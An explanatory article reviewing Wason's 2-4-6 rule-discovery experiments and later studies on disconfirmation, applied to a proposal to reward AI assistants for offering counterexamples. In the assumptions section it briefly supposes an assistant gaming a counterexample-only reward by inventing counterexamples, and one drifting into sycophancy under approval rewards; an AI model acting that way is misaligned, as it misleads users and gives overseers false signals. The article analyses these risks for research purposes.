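# Training an AI assistant to offer counterexamples: what the 2-4-6 rule-discovery experiments do and do not justify

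## The 2-4-6 task and the training proposal drawn from it

The 2-4-6 task is a laboratory puzzle for studying how people test their own ideas. An experimenter thinks of a rule about sets of three numbers and tells the participant that 2-4-6 fits it. The participant proposes other triples, hears whether each one fits, and tries to name the rule. The psychologist Peter Wason published the first experiment with this task in 1960. Most of his participants tried triples that fit their first idea and then confidently named a wrong rule. The few whose first answer was right had tried more triples that did not fit their ideas.

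Psychologists often cite the result as evidence of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that agrees with what one already believes. People bring half-tested hypotheses to AI assistants every day, and the result suggests that developers could train the assistants by rewarding them for answering with a counterexample. How far the experiments support this idea depends on what Wason measured and on how the reward affects the model.

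### How a session runs

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, saw each participant individually. He told the participant that 2, 4, 6 conformed to a simple rule about the relation between the numbers, whatever their size. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order of magnitude", and the participant had to discover it with as few triples as possible. The participant wrote down a triple and a reason for choosing it. Wason said whether the triple conformed to the rule, and the participant noted the answer and wrote another. Participants were to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. If the announcement was wrong, Wason told them so and the session continued until they found the rule, gave up or reached 45 minutes.

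One third-year student, a woman of 25, found it in nine minutes with these triples:

| Triple | Her reason | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 12-24-36 | last digits are even and go up by 2 | fits |
| 8-10-12 | even numbers going up by 2 | fits |
| 2-6-10 | even numbers going up by 4 | fits |
| 6-4-2 | even numbers going down by 2 | does not fit |
| 2-6-8 | even numbers in ascending order | fits |
| 8-54-98 | even numbers in ascending order | fits |
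| 1-17-23 | ascending numbers | fits |
| 1-18-23 | ascending numbers | fits |
| 1-2-3 | ascending numbers | fits |

She then announced "ascending numbers", her first and only announcement.

A 19-year-old first-year student did worse. She began with 1-3-5, 16-18-20 and 99-101-103, which all fitted the actual rule, and announced that the rule was adding two. This was wrong. She tried 1-5-9, which also fitted, and announced that the middle number is the mean of the outer two. This was wrong too. After 6-10-14, 7-11-15 and 2-25-48 all fitted, she announced that the difference between the first two numbers, added to the second, gives the third, which is her previous rule in other words. She tried four more triples and gave up at 45 minutes. Before each of her three announcements, she had tried only triples that fitted the rule she was about to announce.

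### Hypothesis, true rule and counterexample

In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) introduced notation to distinguish the learner's rule from the experimenter's. The *hypothesis*, H, is the rule the learner currently believes, and the *true rule*, T, is the rule that actually determines which cases belong. Each letter also stands for the set of cases that fit its rule. If a learner believes "increasing by 2" when the true rule is "increasing numbers", the triple 10-12-14 is in both H and T, while 1-17-23 is only in T. The notation also applies outside the laboratory. For example, H could be the stars that an astronomer expects to have planets, and T the stars that do.

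A *verdict* is the answer "fits" or "does not fit" for a proposed case. The true verdict for 3-2-1 is "does not fit". In a *positive test*, the learner tries a case inside H, such as 6-8-10, and expects it to fit the true rule. In a *negative test*, the learner tries a case outside H, such as 6-4-2, and expects it not to fit. A *counterexample* is a case on which H and T disagree, so its true verdict refutes the hypothesis. The case 2-4-7 is a counterexample here because it rises, but not by 2.

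Choosing a triple that breaks a hypothesis is easily confused with trying to refute it. A learner who thinks the rule is "increasing by 2" expects 6-4-2 not to fit. The verdict is "does not fit", so the hypothesis survives. Wason pointed out, about this same triple, that only a triple that fits the true rule and breaks the hypothesis can eliminate a hypothesis of this kind. Positive tests, which use triples that fit the hypothesis, cannot eliminate it here, because every triple that rises by 2 also fits the true rule that the numbers rise. With other pairs of rules, a positive test can refute the hypothesis.

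### What Wason found

The participants were 29 psychology undergraduates, 17 men and 12 women. Six announced the right rule on their first attempt, 22 announced a wrong one, and one never announced a rule. Of the 22, ten were right on their second announcement, nine were wrong again, and three made no further announcement. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), which adapts the task for language models, reports that 21 of the 29 had found the rule by the end. The discovery rate, the share of participants who end by stating the true rule, was therefore 72 percent. The common recollection that nearly everybody fails the task is true only of the first announcement.

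To compare strategies, Wason divided the number of triples that were incompatible with a participant's stated reasons by the number that were compatible with them. A lower ratio indicates more confirmation bias. The mean was 1.79 for the six participants whose first announcement was right and 0.24 for the 22 whose first announcement was wrong. If strategy and success were unrelated, a gap this large would occur in about two of every ten thousand experiments (one-tailed p = 0.0002). Fifteen of the 22 tried no incompatible triples before their first announcement. At the second announcement, the means were 0.50 for those who were right and 0.19 for those who were wrong, but this difference was just short of statistical significance.

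This is a correlation in a small sample, and the 1.79 figure is based on six people. The students chose their own strategies. The six also proposed an average of 8.0 triples before announcing a rule, against 3.68 for the others, so patience might explain both their varied tests and their success. University training might also explain both, since all six were in their second or third year, while 11 of the 29 participants were first-years.

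Wason's way of counting raises a further difficulty, because a high ratio may pick out people who keep thinking of new rules as well as people who set out to prove themselves wrong. He compared each reason on the record sheet with the triple beside it and with every later triple. In the successful run above, the reason "even numbers going up by 2" therefore adds one compatible triple, 8-10-12, and seven incompatible ones. Yet each of the student's nine triples fits the reason she wrote beside it. If those reasons are taken as her successive hypotheses, she made nine positive tests and no negative ones. She found counterexamples to her early ideas by choosing triples with a newer idea in mind: 2-6-10 is a counterexample to "even numbers going up by 2", and 1-17-23 is a counterexample to "even numbers in ascending order". Jhaveri and colleagues compare each test only with the current hypothesis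 and divide the number of negative tests by the number of positive ones, so their ratios are not directly comparable with Wason's.

Evans and Johnson-Laird (2003), in the obituary *Peter Wason (1924–2003)*, quote Wason's later protest that the point of the task was to see how people behaved once confirming evidence had supported their hypotheses. He did not intend it to measure what helps people find rules. In a follow-up study, he asked people who had announced a wrong rule how they could find out if they were wrong. Most replied that they would go on producing triples that fitted their rule. This is good evidence that people habitually test examples that fit their hypotheses, but weaker evidence about how to correct that habit.

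### How developers train an assistant

An AI assistant begins as a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train it further, in stages that Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out. One is *imitation training*, which the field calls supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect conversations with example answers and adjust the model until it gives those answers a higher probability. For a conversation x and an example answer made of the word-pieces y₁ to yₙ, training lowers the quantity

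$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}),$$

which is small when the model would have been likely to write the example itself. An assistant can learn to offer counterexamples this way, from a stack of conversations in which somebody offers them.

In *reinforcement learning* the model writes its own answers. A scoring procedure gives each answer a number, the reward, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely. Rewarding a behaviour means choosing a scoring procedure that gives higher numbers when the behaviour appears. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes both stages for ChatGPT and lists some of what goes into the score, including whether an answer is correct and whether users like it. An answer can do well on one of these and badly on the other. An *approval reward* depends on whether users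 or raters like an answer, while a *truth-based reward* depends on a check against the true rule. Neither measures whether the user went on to discover anything, unless the developers build that into the score.

### The proposal and its assumptions

The proposal is to reward an assistant for giving users counterexamples to their hypotheses. If a user thinks the rule is "increasing by 2", the assistant would point out that 2-4-7 also fits. If a user thinks all mammals bear live young, it would mention the platypus, which lays eggs.

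Related proposals already exist. *Beyond "Hallucinations"* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2025) recommends building "structured disagreement" into AI systems so that users do not mistake agreement for proof, but the paper is conceptual and reports no experiment to support this. In mathematics, *Learning to Disprove* (2026) and *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) both describe training models to refute false conjectures with counterexamples that software checks. But those models work on a stated conjecture, and their training can succeed without changing anyone's beliefs.

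To get from Wason's students to a better assistant, the proposal needs five things to be true.

1. *Seeking disconfirmation causes discovery.* Wason's data fit this, but they fit patience, training and a ready supply of alternative ideas about as well. If one of those did the work, more counterexamples need not mean more discovery. The direct test is to change people's strategy and see whether they find the rule more often, which later experimenters tried.

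2. *Other questions resemble this task.* Wason built the puzzle so that the obvious hypotheses would be narrower than the true rule, and critics complained as early as 1962 that it misled people. He conceded that familiar number-series puzzles, with their single right continuation, might have led participants to assume that only one rule could fit 2-4-6. Klayman and Ha list three further simplifications that laboratory tasks of this type share. The feedback is free of error. One rule is correct, and every other counts as wrong however close it comes. And the correct rule must admit every case that belongs and exclude every case that does not. A user wondering whether coffee causes her headaches has none of these. She may drink coffee on Monday and feel fine, and her hypothesis may still be roughly right.

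3. *A supplied example works like one the learner found.* Wason's participants invented every triple and wrote down why. An assistant's user would do neither. The student who gave up also shows that hearing "wrong" does not always dislodge an idea, and in more than half the cases the first triple after a wrong announcement still fitted the rule that Wason had just rejected. The nearest experiment to the proposal is by Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, who had a chatbot supply the triples.

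4. *The verdict is true.* Wason knew the rule, so his answers could not mislead. He saw that this was a luxury: "In real life there is no authority to pronounce judgement". An assistant would often supply the case and the verdict together, and if the verdict is false, a user may drop a hypothesis that was correct.

5. *The reward produces valid counterexamples.* Reinforcement learning makes more likely whatever the scoring procedure scores highly, including a case that merely looks like a counterexample. The risk is plainest when the user is already right. H and T are then the same set and no counterexample exists, so the honest answer is *abstention*, in which the assistant tells the user that it has found none. A score that pays only for counterexamples gives nothing for that answer and may pay for an invented one. An approval reward brings the opposite danger, *sycophancy*, an assistant's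 tendency to fit its answers to what the user believes or wants to hear, at the expense of accuracy. A user who dislikes contradiction can mark down a perfectly good counterexample.

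## What happened when people were told or helped to look for disconfirmation

After Wason, experimenters changed people's strategies to test whether looking for disconfirmation helps them discover the rule. People who were told to disconfirm did test different triples, but they discovered the rule more often in only some of the studies. Larger gains came from changes that involved little mention of refutation, such as asking for two rules instead of one or having people think of the opposite of each property of 2-4-6.

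### Instructions to disconfirm

Tweney, Doherty and colleagues (1980) ran four experiments on the 2-4-6 task. In the first, they explained to participants that a hypothesis is proved wrong if a triple it excludes turns out to fit the rule. *Training People to Think in Opposites Facilitates the Falsification Process* (Branchini, Burro and Bianchi, 2023) reprints part of the instructions, which use the example of somebody who thinks the rule is "three equal numbers". If 5-7-9 fits the rule, that person learns that the idea is wrong from a triple they did not expect to fit. Participants took up the strategy easily but did not find the rule any more efficiently. In the second experiment, the team let participants build up a strong hypothesis from confirming evidence before mentioning disconfirmation, but this made no difference either. In the third, they taught participants to work with several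 hypotheses at each step, and performance got worse.

Gorman and Gorman (1984), in *A Comparison of Disconfirmatory, Confirmatory and Control Strategies on Wason's 2-4-6 Task*, asked some participants to confirm their guesses and others to disconfirm them, and gave a control group no strategy. The disconfirming participants solved the problem significantly more often than the rest and obtained more refuting evidence. Gorman and Gorman attributed the contrast with earlier failures to not telling participants whether their guesses were right or wrong until the experiment was over.

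This explanation makes sense because, in Wason's procedure, a participant who announces "increasing by 2" is told that the rule is wrong, even if they have tried only triples that rise by 2. Without that feedback, a participant can discover the mistake only from the triples, so the choice of triples matters more. The explanation rests on a comparison between separate studies, which may have differed in other ways. If it is right, it somewhat supports the training proposal, because people outside the laboratory seldom have an experimenter to tell them when their conclusions are wrong.

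Groups also did better when told to disconfirm. *How disconfirmatory, confirmatory and combined strategies affect group problem solving* (1984) reports on groups playing a card game with a hidden rule. Groups told to disconfirm, by playing cards they thought would be wrong, solved 72 percent of their problems, compared with 50 percent for groups that combined the strategies and 25 percent for groups told to confirm. Part of the gap may exist because the instruction to confirm made groups do worse, since none of the three figures comes from groups left to choose their own strategy.

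The advantage also depended on feedback that the groups could trust. *How the possibility of error affects falsification on a task* describes a study with the same rules, in which groups of four knew that up to 20 percent of the feedback might be wrong. Disconfirming groups no longer did better than the others. Feedback that contradicted a hypothesis might now be wrong, so a group could not safely drop the hypothesis because of it.

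Instructions to disconfirm failed again when the rule was broader. Gorman, Stafford and Gorman (1987), in *Disconfirmation and Dual Hypotheses on a More Difficult Version*, replaced "ascending numbers" with "three different numbers". Participants told to disconfirm proposed more triples that did not fit their hypotheses, but they could not get the disconfirming evidence they needed and did not solve the problem significantly more often than the confirming or control groups.

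Some arithmetic shows how hard that evidence is to find. Take all the ordered triples that one can make from the whole numbers 1 to 100. The share that repeats at least one number, and so does not fit the new rule, is

$$1-\frac{100\cdot 99\cdot 98}{100^3}\approx 0.03.$$

Under Wason's rule, "ascending numbers", about 84 percent of the same triples do not fit, so a participant who varies triples freely will soon find one that doesn't. Under the rule "three different numbers", the same participant can discard "increasing by 2" and then "increasing", and still be told that every triple fits until they think to repeat a number, which they may not do even if they are willing to be wrong.

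In a more complex task, instructions to refute even did harm. Garavan, Doherty and Mynatt, in *When Falsification Fails*, gave 20 science students two hours to work out the laws of motion in a computer world of 55 shapes. The students fired particles, which swerved because most shapes had invisible boundaries that deflected particles coming from outside. Half the students had first practised thinking up several hypotheses and trying to refute them, and they understood less of this world at the end than the other half (p = 0.04).

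Some participants seemed to treat disproving hypotheses as the goal and to forget about the laws. They also dropped good ideas too early. One student correctly suspected that something surrounded a white rectangle. He fired a particle from inside the boundary, where nothing deflects it, and dismissed the idea two shots later. The study is small, and it combined two instructions, so the harm may have come from considering several hypotheses at once, which had already hurt performance in the third experiment by Tweney and colleagues.

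### Trying to refute one's best guess

Participants who follow an instruction to disconfirm may not be trying to refute their hypothesis. Cowley and Byrne (2005), in *When Falsification is the Only Path to Truth*, distinguish the triple a participant tests from the result he or she expects. A participant who believes the rule is "even numbers ascending in twos" and tries 5-10-15 is trying to refute that hypothesis only if he or she expects the triple to fit the experimenter's rule. If the participant expects it not to fit, the test is an attempt to confirm the hypothesis.

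The psychologist Fenna Poletiek recorded these expectations in a 1996 experiment, whose results Cowley and Byrne summarise. She asked one group to test their best guess in a way that would get it rejected. Of their tests, 54 percent were negative tests that they expected to come back "does not fit", and another 32 percent were positive tests that they expected to fit. So at least 86 percent of the group's tests were attempts to confirm the guess. Poletiek concluded that people cannot make sense of the instruction to refute.

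The logical difficulty behind this is that an honest attempt to refute a best guess seems to require at least the beginnings of another idea. A person's best guess is the rule whose predictions they believe. To expect 5-10-15 to fit, a participant must already suspect that the numbers need not go up in twos, and by then "ascending in twos" is hardly their best guess.

Cowley-Cunningham (2015), in *Hypothesis Falsification in the 2-4-6 Number Sequence Test*, objects that Poletiek's analysis used only the first triple from each of 94 people, although negative tests tend to appear after the first three triples. This is a fair objection to the strong claim that people cannot refute at all, but it does not remove the difficulty of refuting a best guess.

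In one experiment, people gave up a hypothesis more readily when they were told it was someone else's. Cowley and Byrne gave 32 members of the public the hypothesis "even numbers ascending in twos", telling half that it was their own and half that it belonged to an imaginary participant called Peter. None of them knew the true rule. Triples that broke the hypothesis but that people expected to fit the true rule made up 32 percent of the tests of Peter's hypothesis and 7 percent of the tests of their own, although in groups this small the difference was not statistically reliable. Ten of 16 people gave up Peter's hypothesis and four of 16 gave up their own, which was a reliable difference. Even the people testing "their own" hypothesis had been given it by the experimenters at the start of the session, so a belief that somebody has worked out alone and defended for years is probably harder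 to give up.

In their other experiment, with 64 people, Cowley and Byrne told some participants the true rule and asked them to test Peter's idea in a way that would help him. Ninety percent of these participants' tests were genuine attempts at refutation, compared with 22 percent among those who tested the same wrong hypothesis without knowing the rule. People understand how to refute a hypothesis when they know the true rule.

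In Cowley-Cunningham's study of 32 students, some kept their hypothesis even with a counterexample on the sheet in front of them. Half of the students were told that an opponent was also testing their hypothesis. Negative tests made up 62 percent of tests with an opponent and 21 percent without. The students expected most of these triples not to fit the rule, so they were still trying to confirm their hypothesis, but some triples did fit and refuted it. Even so, 44 percent of the students with an opponent ended by endorsing the wrong rule, compared with 62 percent of those without, and the difference was not reliable.

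### Asking for two rules

In their fourth experiment, Tweney and colleagues told participants that there were two rules to find, DAX and MED. DAX was the old rule, "ascending numbers", and MED covered every other triple. For each proposed triple, the experimenter answered "DAX" or "MED" instead of "fits" or "does not fit". Although both pairs of answers carry the same information, Tweney and colleagues reported what they called a dramatic increase in performance. According to Garavan and colleagues, 60 percent of participants had the DAX rule right at their first announcement. The usual figure is about 20 percent.

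The two-rule version also helped with the harder rule, "three different numbers", where instructions to disconfirm had made no significant difference. In their second experiment, Gorman and colleagues called this rule DAX and made MED "two or more numbers the same". Of the participants who looked for both rules, 88 percent solved the problem, compared with 21 percent in a control group.

Participants in the 1980 two-rule experiment made fewer negative tests than the people whom Tweney's team had told to disconfirm, as both Garavan and colleagues and Klayman and Ha point out. They should have made more if a deliberate search for refutation were what produces discovery. The two-rule participants tested two ideas in turn, each with examples that they expected to fit. A participant who suspects that MED means "descending" tries 9-7-5, hoping to be told that it is MED, and in finding a MED example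 also learns where DAX stops. Gorman and colleagues saw this happen with the broader rule, when looking for MED triples forced people to the limits of DAX.

Cowley-Cunningham reviews several explanations that psychologists have proposed for the effect. One is that people pay more attention to "MED" than to "no" because "MED" sounds like a result and "no" sounds like a failure, but later participants did well whatever the labels. Another is that two rules are easy to hold in mind together when they exclude each other, but discovery rates stayed similar when a triple could also count as "DAX or MED".

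People seem to do better at the task when they want to find triples that break the rule. *Utilities in the 2-4-6 Task* describes an experiment that put the puzzle inside a practical story, where number sequences helped reach a goal. When sequences that broke the rule were worth more than sequences that obeyed it, participants tested more diligently and inventively, and significantly more of them found the rule, even without being taught to seek refutation.

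The most telling results come from Gale and Ball, two psychologists who kept the two-rule version and varied the example of MED that participants saw at the start. Everybody knew that 2-4-6 was DAX. Branchini, Bianchi and Burro (2025), in *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task*, give the success rates:

| Example of MED | How it differs from 2-4-6 | Success rate |
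|---|---|---|
| 6-4-2 | direction | about 75% |
| 9-8-1 | direction and spacing | about 34% |
| 4-4-4 | equal instead of unequal numbers | about 20% |

A participant who believes that DAX is "increasing by 2" will correctly predict that 6-4-2, 9-8-1 and 4-4-4 do not belong to DAX, so none of these triples is a counterexample to that hypothesis. The gap of about 55 percentage points in success between 6-4-2 and 4-4-4 therefore cannot come from a difference in how well the triples refute it. The two-rule format cannot explain the gap either, since all participants had it, and those with 4-4-4 succeeded no more often than people usually do with a single rule.

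Gale and Ball explain the gap with the idea of a contrast class, the few alternatives that come to mind when somebody denies something. When people hear that John is not drinking coffee, they imagine tea or hot chocolate but not whisky, although whisky is not coffee either. Seeing the triple 6-4-2 next to 2-4-6 makes people think of "descending", which makes them notice "ascending". Seeing 4-4-4 makes them think of "all the same", which leads them away from the rule.

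### Starting from a triple that does not fit

Branchini and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment in which Rossi and colleagues gave one group the usual problem, where 2-4-6 fits the hidden rule "increasing numbers". The other group was told that 2-4-6 did *not* fit the hidden rule, which was "decreasing numbers". Many in that group guessed "ascending odd numbers" and tried triples such as 3-5-7, which did not fit either. Before first announcing a rule, they tried almost twice as many triples as the usual group and were told "does not fit" more than four times as often. More than half of them got the rule right on their first announcement.

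This is better evidence that refutation itself helps. Participants still made positive tests, but now the tests could prove them wrong, because no triple fits both "ascending odd numbers" and "decreasing numbers". Rising sequences failed one after another until people tried falling ones. But the comparison is confounded, because the two groups had different rules to find and different starting information. Falling sequences are also the obvious thing to try once rising ones have been ruled out.

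### Training in opposites

Branchini and colleagues recruited 180 people for their 2025 experiment, 60 in each of three groups. Everyone did the standard task and had three chances to name the rule. Before starting, one group used a row of geometric shapes to learn to pick a property, name its opposite, and build the next test from that opposite. If all the shapes had straight sides, for instance, the next test would use shapes with curved sides. Another group learned only to pick properties and test cases that have them. The last group had no training.

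Of the participants trained in opposites, 78 percent found the rule, compared with 38 percent of those trained to list properties and 37 percent of those with no training. Looking closely at 2-4-6 does not explain the benefit, because the property group did that too. Persistence does not explain it either, because the untrained group tried more triples before each announcement than either trained group. Extra time to think may have helped a little, since successful participants in both trained groups took longer than successful untrained ones, but the property group also took extra time and did barely better than the untrained group.

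The 2023 paper by Branchini and colleagues compares 60 people trained in opposites with 60 who had no training. Its percentages correspond to 27 trained participants being right at their first announcement, compared with three untrained ones. Overall, 47 trained and 22 untrained participants succeeded. The 2025 paper reports identical counts for the same two conditions, so it is safer to treat the two papers as one result than as an experiment and its replication.

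The trained groups' advantage was in trying descending triples. In the 2023 data, 95 percent of the trained group tried at least one, compared with 60 percent of the untrained group. In the 2025 data, the trained group tried more of them and tried them sooner. But a descending triple does not refute any of the usual first guesses.

Rising triples with odd numbers, such as 3-5-7, or uneven gaps, such as 2-4-10, refute such guesses. The untrained group tried triples with odd numbers about as often as the group trained in opposites, and the groups did not differ significantly in how often they tried triples with uneven gaps. These counts include some descending triples, so they don't measure counterexamples exactly, but they give no sign that the untrained participants lacked counterexamples.

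Participants seem to have missed that "ascending" could be a separate property. Branchini and colleagues cite earlier work in which people looking at 2-4-6 saw "going up in twos" as a single pattern and rarely noticed the going up by itself. Reversing the order separates the two. A triple such as 3-5-7 or 2-4-10 can then help, because the participant has another rule to consider when "increasing by 2" fails.

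Training people to think in opposites is also less demanding than telling them to refute themselves. Farris and Revlin (1989), in *Sensible reasoning in two tasks*, had already described undergraduates who reason this way without training. A student who suspects "even numbers" supposes that this is false, considers "odd numbers" instead, and tries 3-5-7. The triple is a positive test of "odd numbers", and if it fits the experimenter's rule, it refutes "even numbers". An experimenter who checks only whether each triple fits the hypothesis that prompted it will see confirmation bias. Wason's successful student reasoned in much the same way as these undergraduates.

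### Refutation or a better alternative

These results have two possible explanations. Refutation may help in itself, and the changes to the task may work by producing more of it. Or people may need to be led to an alternative that differs from their hypothesis along the right dimension, and refutation may be useful mainly when they have such an alternative. To distinguish between these explanations, we have to count how many people drop a wrong hypothesis separately from how many find the right one.

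Cowley-Cunningham ran two experiments with 16 people in each group. Everyone tested Peter's hypothesis, "even numbers ascending in twos", while the true rule was "any ascending numbers". Some also heard that another participant, James, had a different idea.

| Experiment | James's idea | Rejected Peter's hypothesis | Found the true rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the alternative | any ascending numbers | 81% | 50% |
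| Quality of the alternative | numbers ascending in twos | 94% | 44% |
| Quality of the alternative | even numbers ascending in twos that end in 2, 4, 6 | 69% | 12% |
| Presence of an alternative | any ascending numbers | 69% | 50% |
| Presence of an alternative | "something else" | 81% | 31% |
| Presence of an alternative | none | 81% | 19% |

In the group that heard nothing about James, 13 of 16 people correctly rejected Peter's hypothesis, but only three found the rule. They had tried to refute it with about as many triples as the people who had an alternative to think about. Evidently, people can refute a hypothesis without finding a better one.

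James's idea could help even when it was wrong. "Numbers ascending in twos" is incorrect, but it drops one needless restriction from Peter's hypothesis, and seven of the 16 people who heard it found the true rule. Two of the 16 people who heard the version that added a restriction found it. When James's idea was the true rule, half of the people who heard it still did not end up naming it.

The comparisons between groups are shaky because the numbers are small. The paper reports the differences in both experiments as reliable, but by a standard chi-square test, differences at least as large would occur by chance about 6% of the time in the experiment on quality and about 17% of the time in the experiment on presence. The gap between the number of people who rejected Peter's hypothesis and the number who found the rule is much larger, and it does not depend on those comparisons.

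The experiments favour the second reading. It accounts for the differences found with contrast triples, which refutation cannot explain, and for the two-rule participants who succeeded with fewer negative tests. It also fits the failure of instructions when the rule was "three different numbers", where people were willing to disconfirm but had not thought of repeating a number. Gorman and Gorman's success fits both readings, since people trying hard to break a rule about rising numbers may well think of falling ones. Their result also shows that instructions can help when nobody tells people that their guess is wrong. Seeking disconfirmation therefore causes discovery under some conditions, but not all.

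The counterexample 2-4-7 shows a user who believed "increasing by 2" that the belief is wrong, but the user still has to work out what to believe instead. The triple 6-4-2 doesn't refute that belief, but next to 2-4-6 it draws attention to the direction of the numbers. An assistant rewarded only for counterexamples would be rewarded for offering 2-4-7 but not 6-4-2, even though 6-4-2 was associated with the highest success rate in Gale and Ball's experiment.

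An assistant could not simply copy Gale and Ball, who could choose 6-4-2 because they knew the rule and therefore which dimension mattered. Training in opposites doesn't require knowing the rule, so it is the more promising model for an assistant that knows no more about the rule than its user does. But Branchini and colleagues have tested it only on Wason's rule, and "ascending" has an obvious opposite. A user who wonders why sales fell in March could try to reverse dozens of properties, and many, such as the month, have no opposite.

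## When a counterexample can correct a hypothesis

The way a hypothesis is wrong determines where its counterexamples lie. In Wason's puzzle, every counterexample to "increasing by 2" is a triple that the hypothesis excludes, because the true rule is broader. But a user's hypothesis can also be too broad, and then testing cases it excludes is useless. Klayman and Ha worked out which tests can refute a hypothesis in each situation, and which kind is likely to do so more often.

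### Five relations between H and T

A hypothesis can wrongly include a case, which is a *false positive*, or wrongly leave one out, which is a *false negative*. Only positive tests can expose false positives, because those cases are inside H, and only negative tests can expose false negatives. Which errors exist depends on how H and T overlap. The table shows the five possibilities for a learner who believes the rule is "increasing by 2".

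| Relation | Example of a true rule | Positive test that refutes H | Negative test that refutes H |
|---|---|---|---|
| H is inside T | increasing numbers | none exists | 2-4-7 (fits) |
| H surrounds T | consecutive even numbers | 1-3-5 (does not fit) | none exists |
| H and T overlap | three even numbers | 1-3-5 (does not fit) | 4-6-2 (fits) |
| H and T are disjoint | decreasing numbers | any, such as 6-8-10 (does not fit) | 3-2-1 (fits) |
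| H and T are identical | increasing by 2 | none exists | none exists |

The disjoint case is almost impossible in the usual task, because participants know that 2-4-6 fits the rule and build their hypotheses around it. It did arise when Rossi and colleagues told participants that 2-4-6 did not fit. When H and T are identical, every verdict agrees with the hypothesis, but that agreement proves the hypothesis only if there are few enough cases to check them all.

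Klayman and Ha give the example of a manufacturer who believes that television commercials are the way to sell her products. If any visual advertising works, her commercials will keep succeeding, and she will discover her mistake only by trying something she expects to fail, such as a magazine advertisement. If only prime-time commercials work, the magazine advertisement will fail as she expects, and she will discover her mistake only when a commercial fails, such as one shown in the afternoon. If humour is what sells the products, she could learn this from a serious commercial that fails or a funny poster that succeeds. She usually cannot know which of these situations she is in.

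Here, a hypothesis is correct only if it includes every case in T and nothing else. Many everyday claims are weaker. The platypus refutes "all mammals bear live young". A hammerhead shark, which bears live young but is not a mammal, would refute only the stronger claim that mammals are exactly the animals that bear live young.

People often miss this difference. In another of Wason's puzzles, they check the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. They tend to turn over a vowel and an even number, but they should turn over the vowel and an odd number, because nothing on the other side of the even number could break the rule. An assistant therefore has to establish which claim the user is making before it can offer a counterexample.

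### Two senses of "seeking disconfirmation"

Advice to seek disconfirmation can mean testing cases that the hypothesis excludes, or testing the cases most likely to prove it wrong. Klayman and Ha point out that philosophers of science such as Karl Popper recommended looking for likely refutations, whereas psychologists mostly studied whether people test excluded cases. Farris and Revlin, for instance, define disconfirmation as proposing a triple that would not fit the rule if the hypothesis were true.

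Under Wason's rule, both kinds of advice lead to the same triples. They lead to different triples if we swap the rules, so that the learner believes "increasing" and the true rule is "increasing by 2". Suppose she tries 5-5-5, 9-2-4 and 3-2-1. Her hypothesis excludes all three, and so does the true rule. Her incompatible-to-compatible ratio is as high as possible, which would normally count as a sign of low confirmation bias, but she could test such triples forever without discovering her mistake. She would discover it at once if she tried 1-5-9, which fits her hypothesis but not the true rule.

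### Which test refutes more often

A learner who does not know how H and T are related can still estimate which kind of test is more likely to refute H. Let p(t) be the share of all possible cases that are in T, and p(h) the share that are in H. Let z⁺ be the share of positive tests that refute the hypothesis and z⁻ the share of negative tests that do, if the learner picks cases at random from inside or outside H. A positive test refutes H when the case is not in T, so

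$$z^+ = 1 - p(t \mid h) = 1 - \frac{p(t \text{ and } h)}{p(h)}.$$

The cases in both sets are all the cases in T except those outside H. Cases that are in T but outside H make up a share z⁻(1 − p(h)) of the total. Putting this into the first equation gives

$$z^+ = 1 - \frac{p(t) - z^-(1-p(h))}{p(h)} = 1 - \frac{p(t)}{p(h)} + z^-\,\frac{1-p(h)}{p(h)}.$$

If the hypothesis is about the right size, p(h) is close to p(t), the first two terms roughly cancel, and

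$$z^+ \approx z^-\,\frac{1-p(t)}{p(t)}.$$

The fraction is greater than one whenever T covers less than half of the cases, so positive tests then refute the hypothesis more often than negative tests do. H and T are the same size, so there are as many false positives as false negatives. The false positives make up a larger share of H than the false negatives do of the cases outside H, because H is the smaller set.

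How often a doctor finds a counterexample can depend greatly on whom she examines. Suppose that 1 percent of people have a disease, and that her hypothesis about who has it also picks out 1 percent of people but is wrong about half of them. If she examines people the hypothesis picks out, about one in two will be healthy and therefore a counterexample. If she examines the others, about one in 200 will be a counterexample, a patient the hypothesis missed.

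Klayman and Ha argue that these conditions are common. People seldom take a hypothesis seriously if they think it predicts far too many cases or far too few, and the things they try to explain are usually rare. If 80 percent of a population had some disease, researchers would probably ask what made the other 20 percent immune. Their argument is plausible, but they support it with examples rather than a survey of the hypotheses people hold.

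The 1,000 ordered triples that can be made from the numbers 1 to 10 show how much depends on the particular rules:

| H (number of triples) | T (number of triples) | Positive tests that refute H | Negative tests that refute H |
|---|---|---|---|
| increasing by 2 (6) | increasing (120) | 0 of 6 (0%) | 114 of 994 (11.5%) |
| increasing (120) | increasing by 2 (6) | 114 of 120 (95%) | 0 of 880 (0%) |
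| increasing by 2 (6) | all even (125) | 3 of 6 (50%) | 122 of 994 (12.3%) |
| increasing (120) | all even (125) | 110 of 120 (92%) | 115 of 880 (13%) |

The top row is Wason's task, where positive tests are useless because the hypothesis is much smaller than the true rule and lies entirely inside it. The breadth of the rule is not the reason, since it covers only 12 percent of the triples. In the third row, the hypothesis is the same and the true rule is almost the same size, yet half of all positive tests refute the hypothesis. When the hypothesis is smaller than the true rule, a learner cannot tell from the sizes alone which test to prefer.

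People do not pick triples at random. A learner who changes only the last number of 2-4-6 has nine other numbers to choose from, and five of them give an increasing triple. Her chance of refuting "increasing by 2" is therefore 56 percent instead of 11.5 percent.

She would do better still if she could check whether her hypothesis covered cases she already knew to be in T. Of the 120 increasing triples, 114 do not increase by 2, so 95 percent of such checks would refute the hypothesis. Klayman and Ha show that, under the same conditions of size and rarity, this is a better way to find false negatives than searching outside H. Wason's participants could not do it, because they started with only one triple they knew to fit. An assistant often can, because it often knows many cases already. To find an exception to "all mammals bear live young", it could go through the mammals it knows, whereas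 a search through egg-laying animals would turn up mostly birds, fish and insects.

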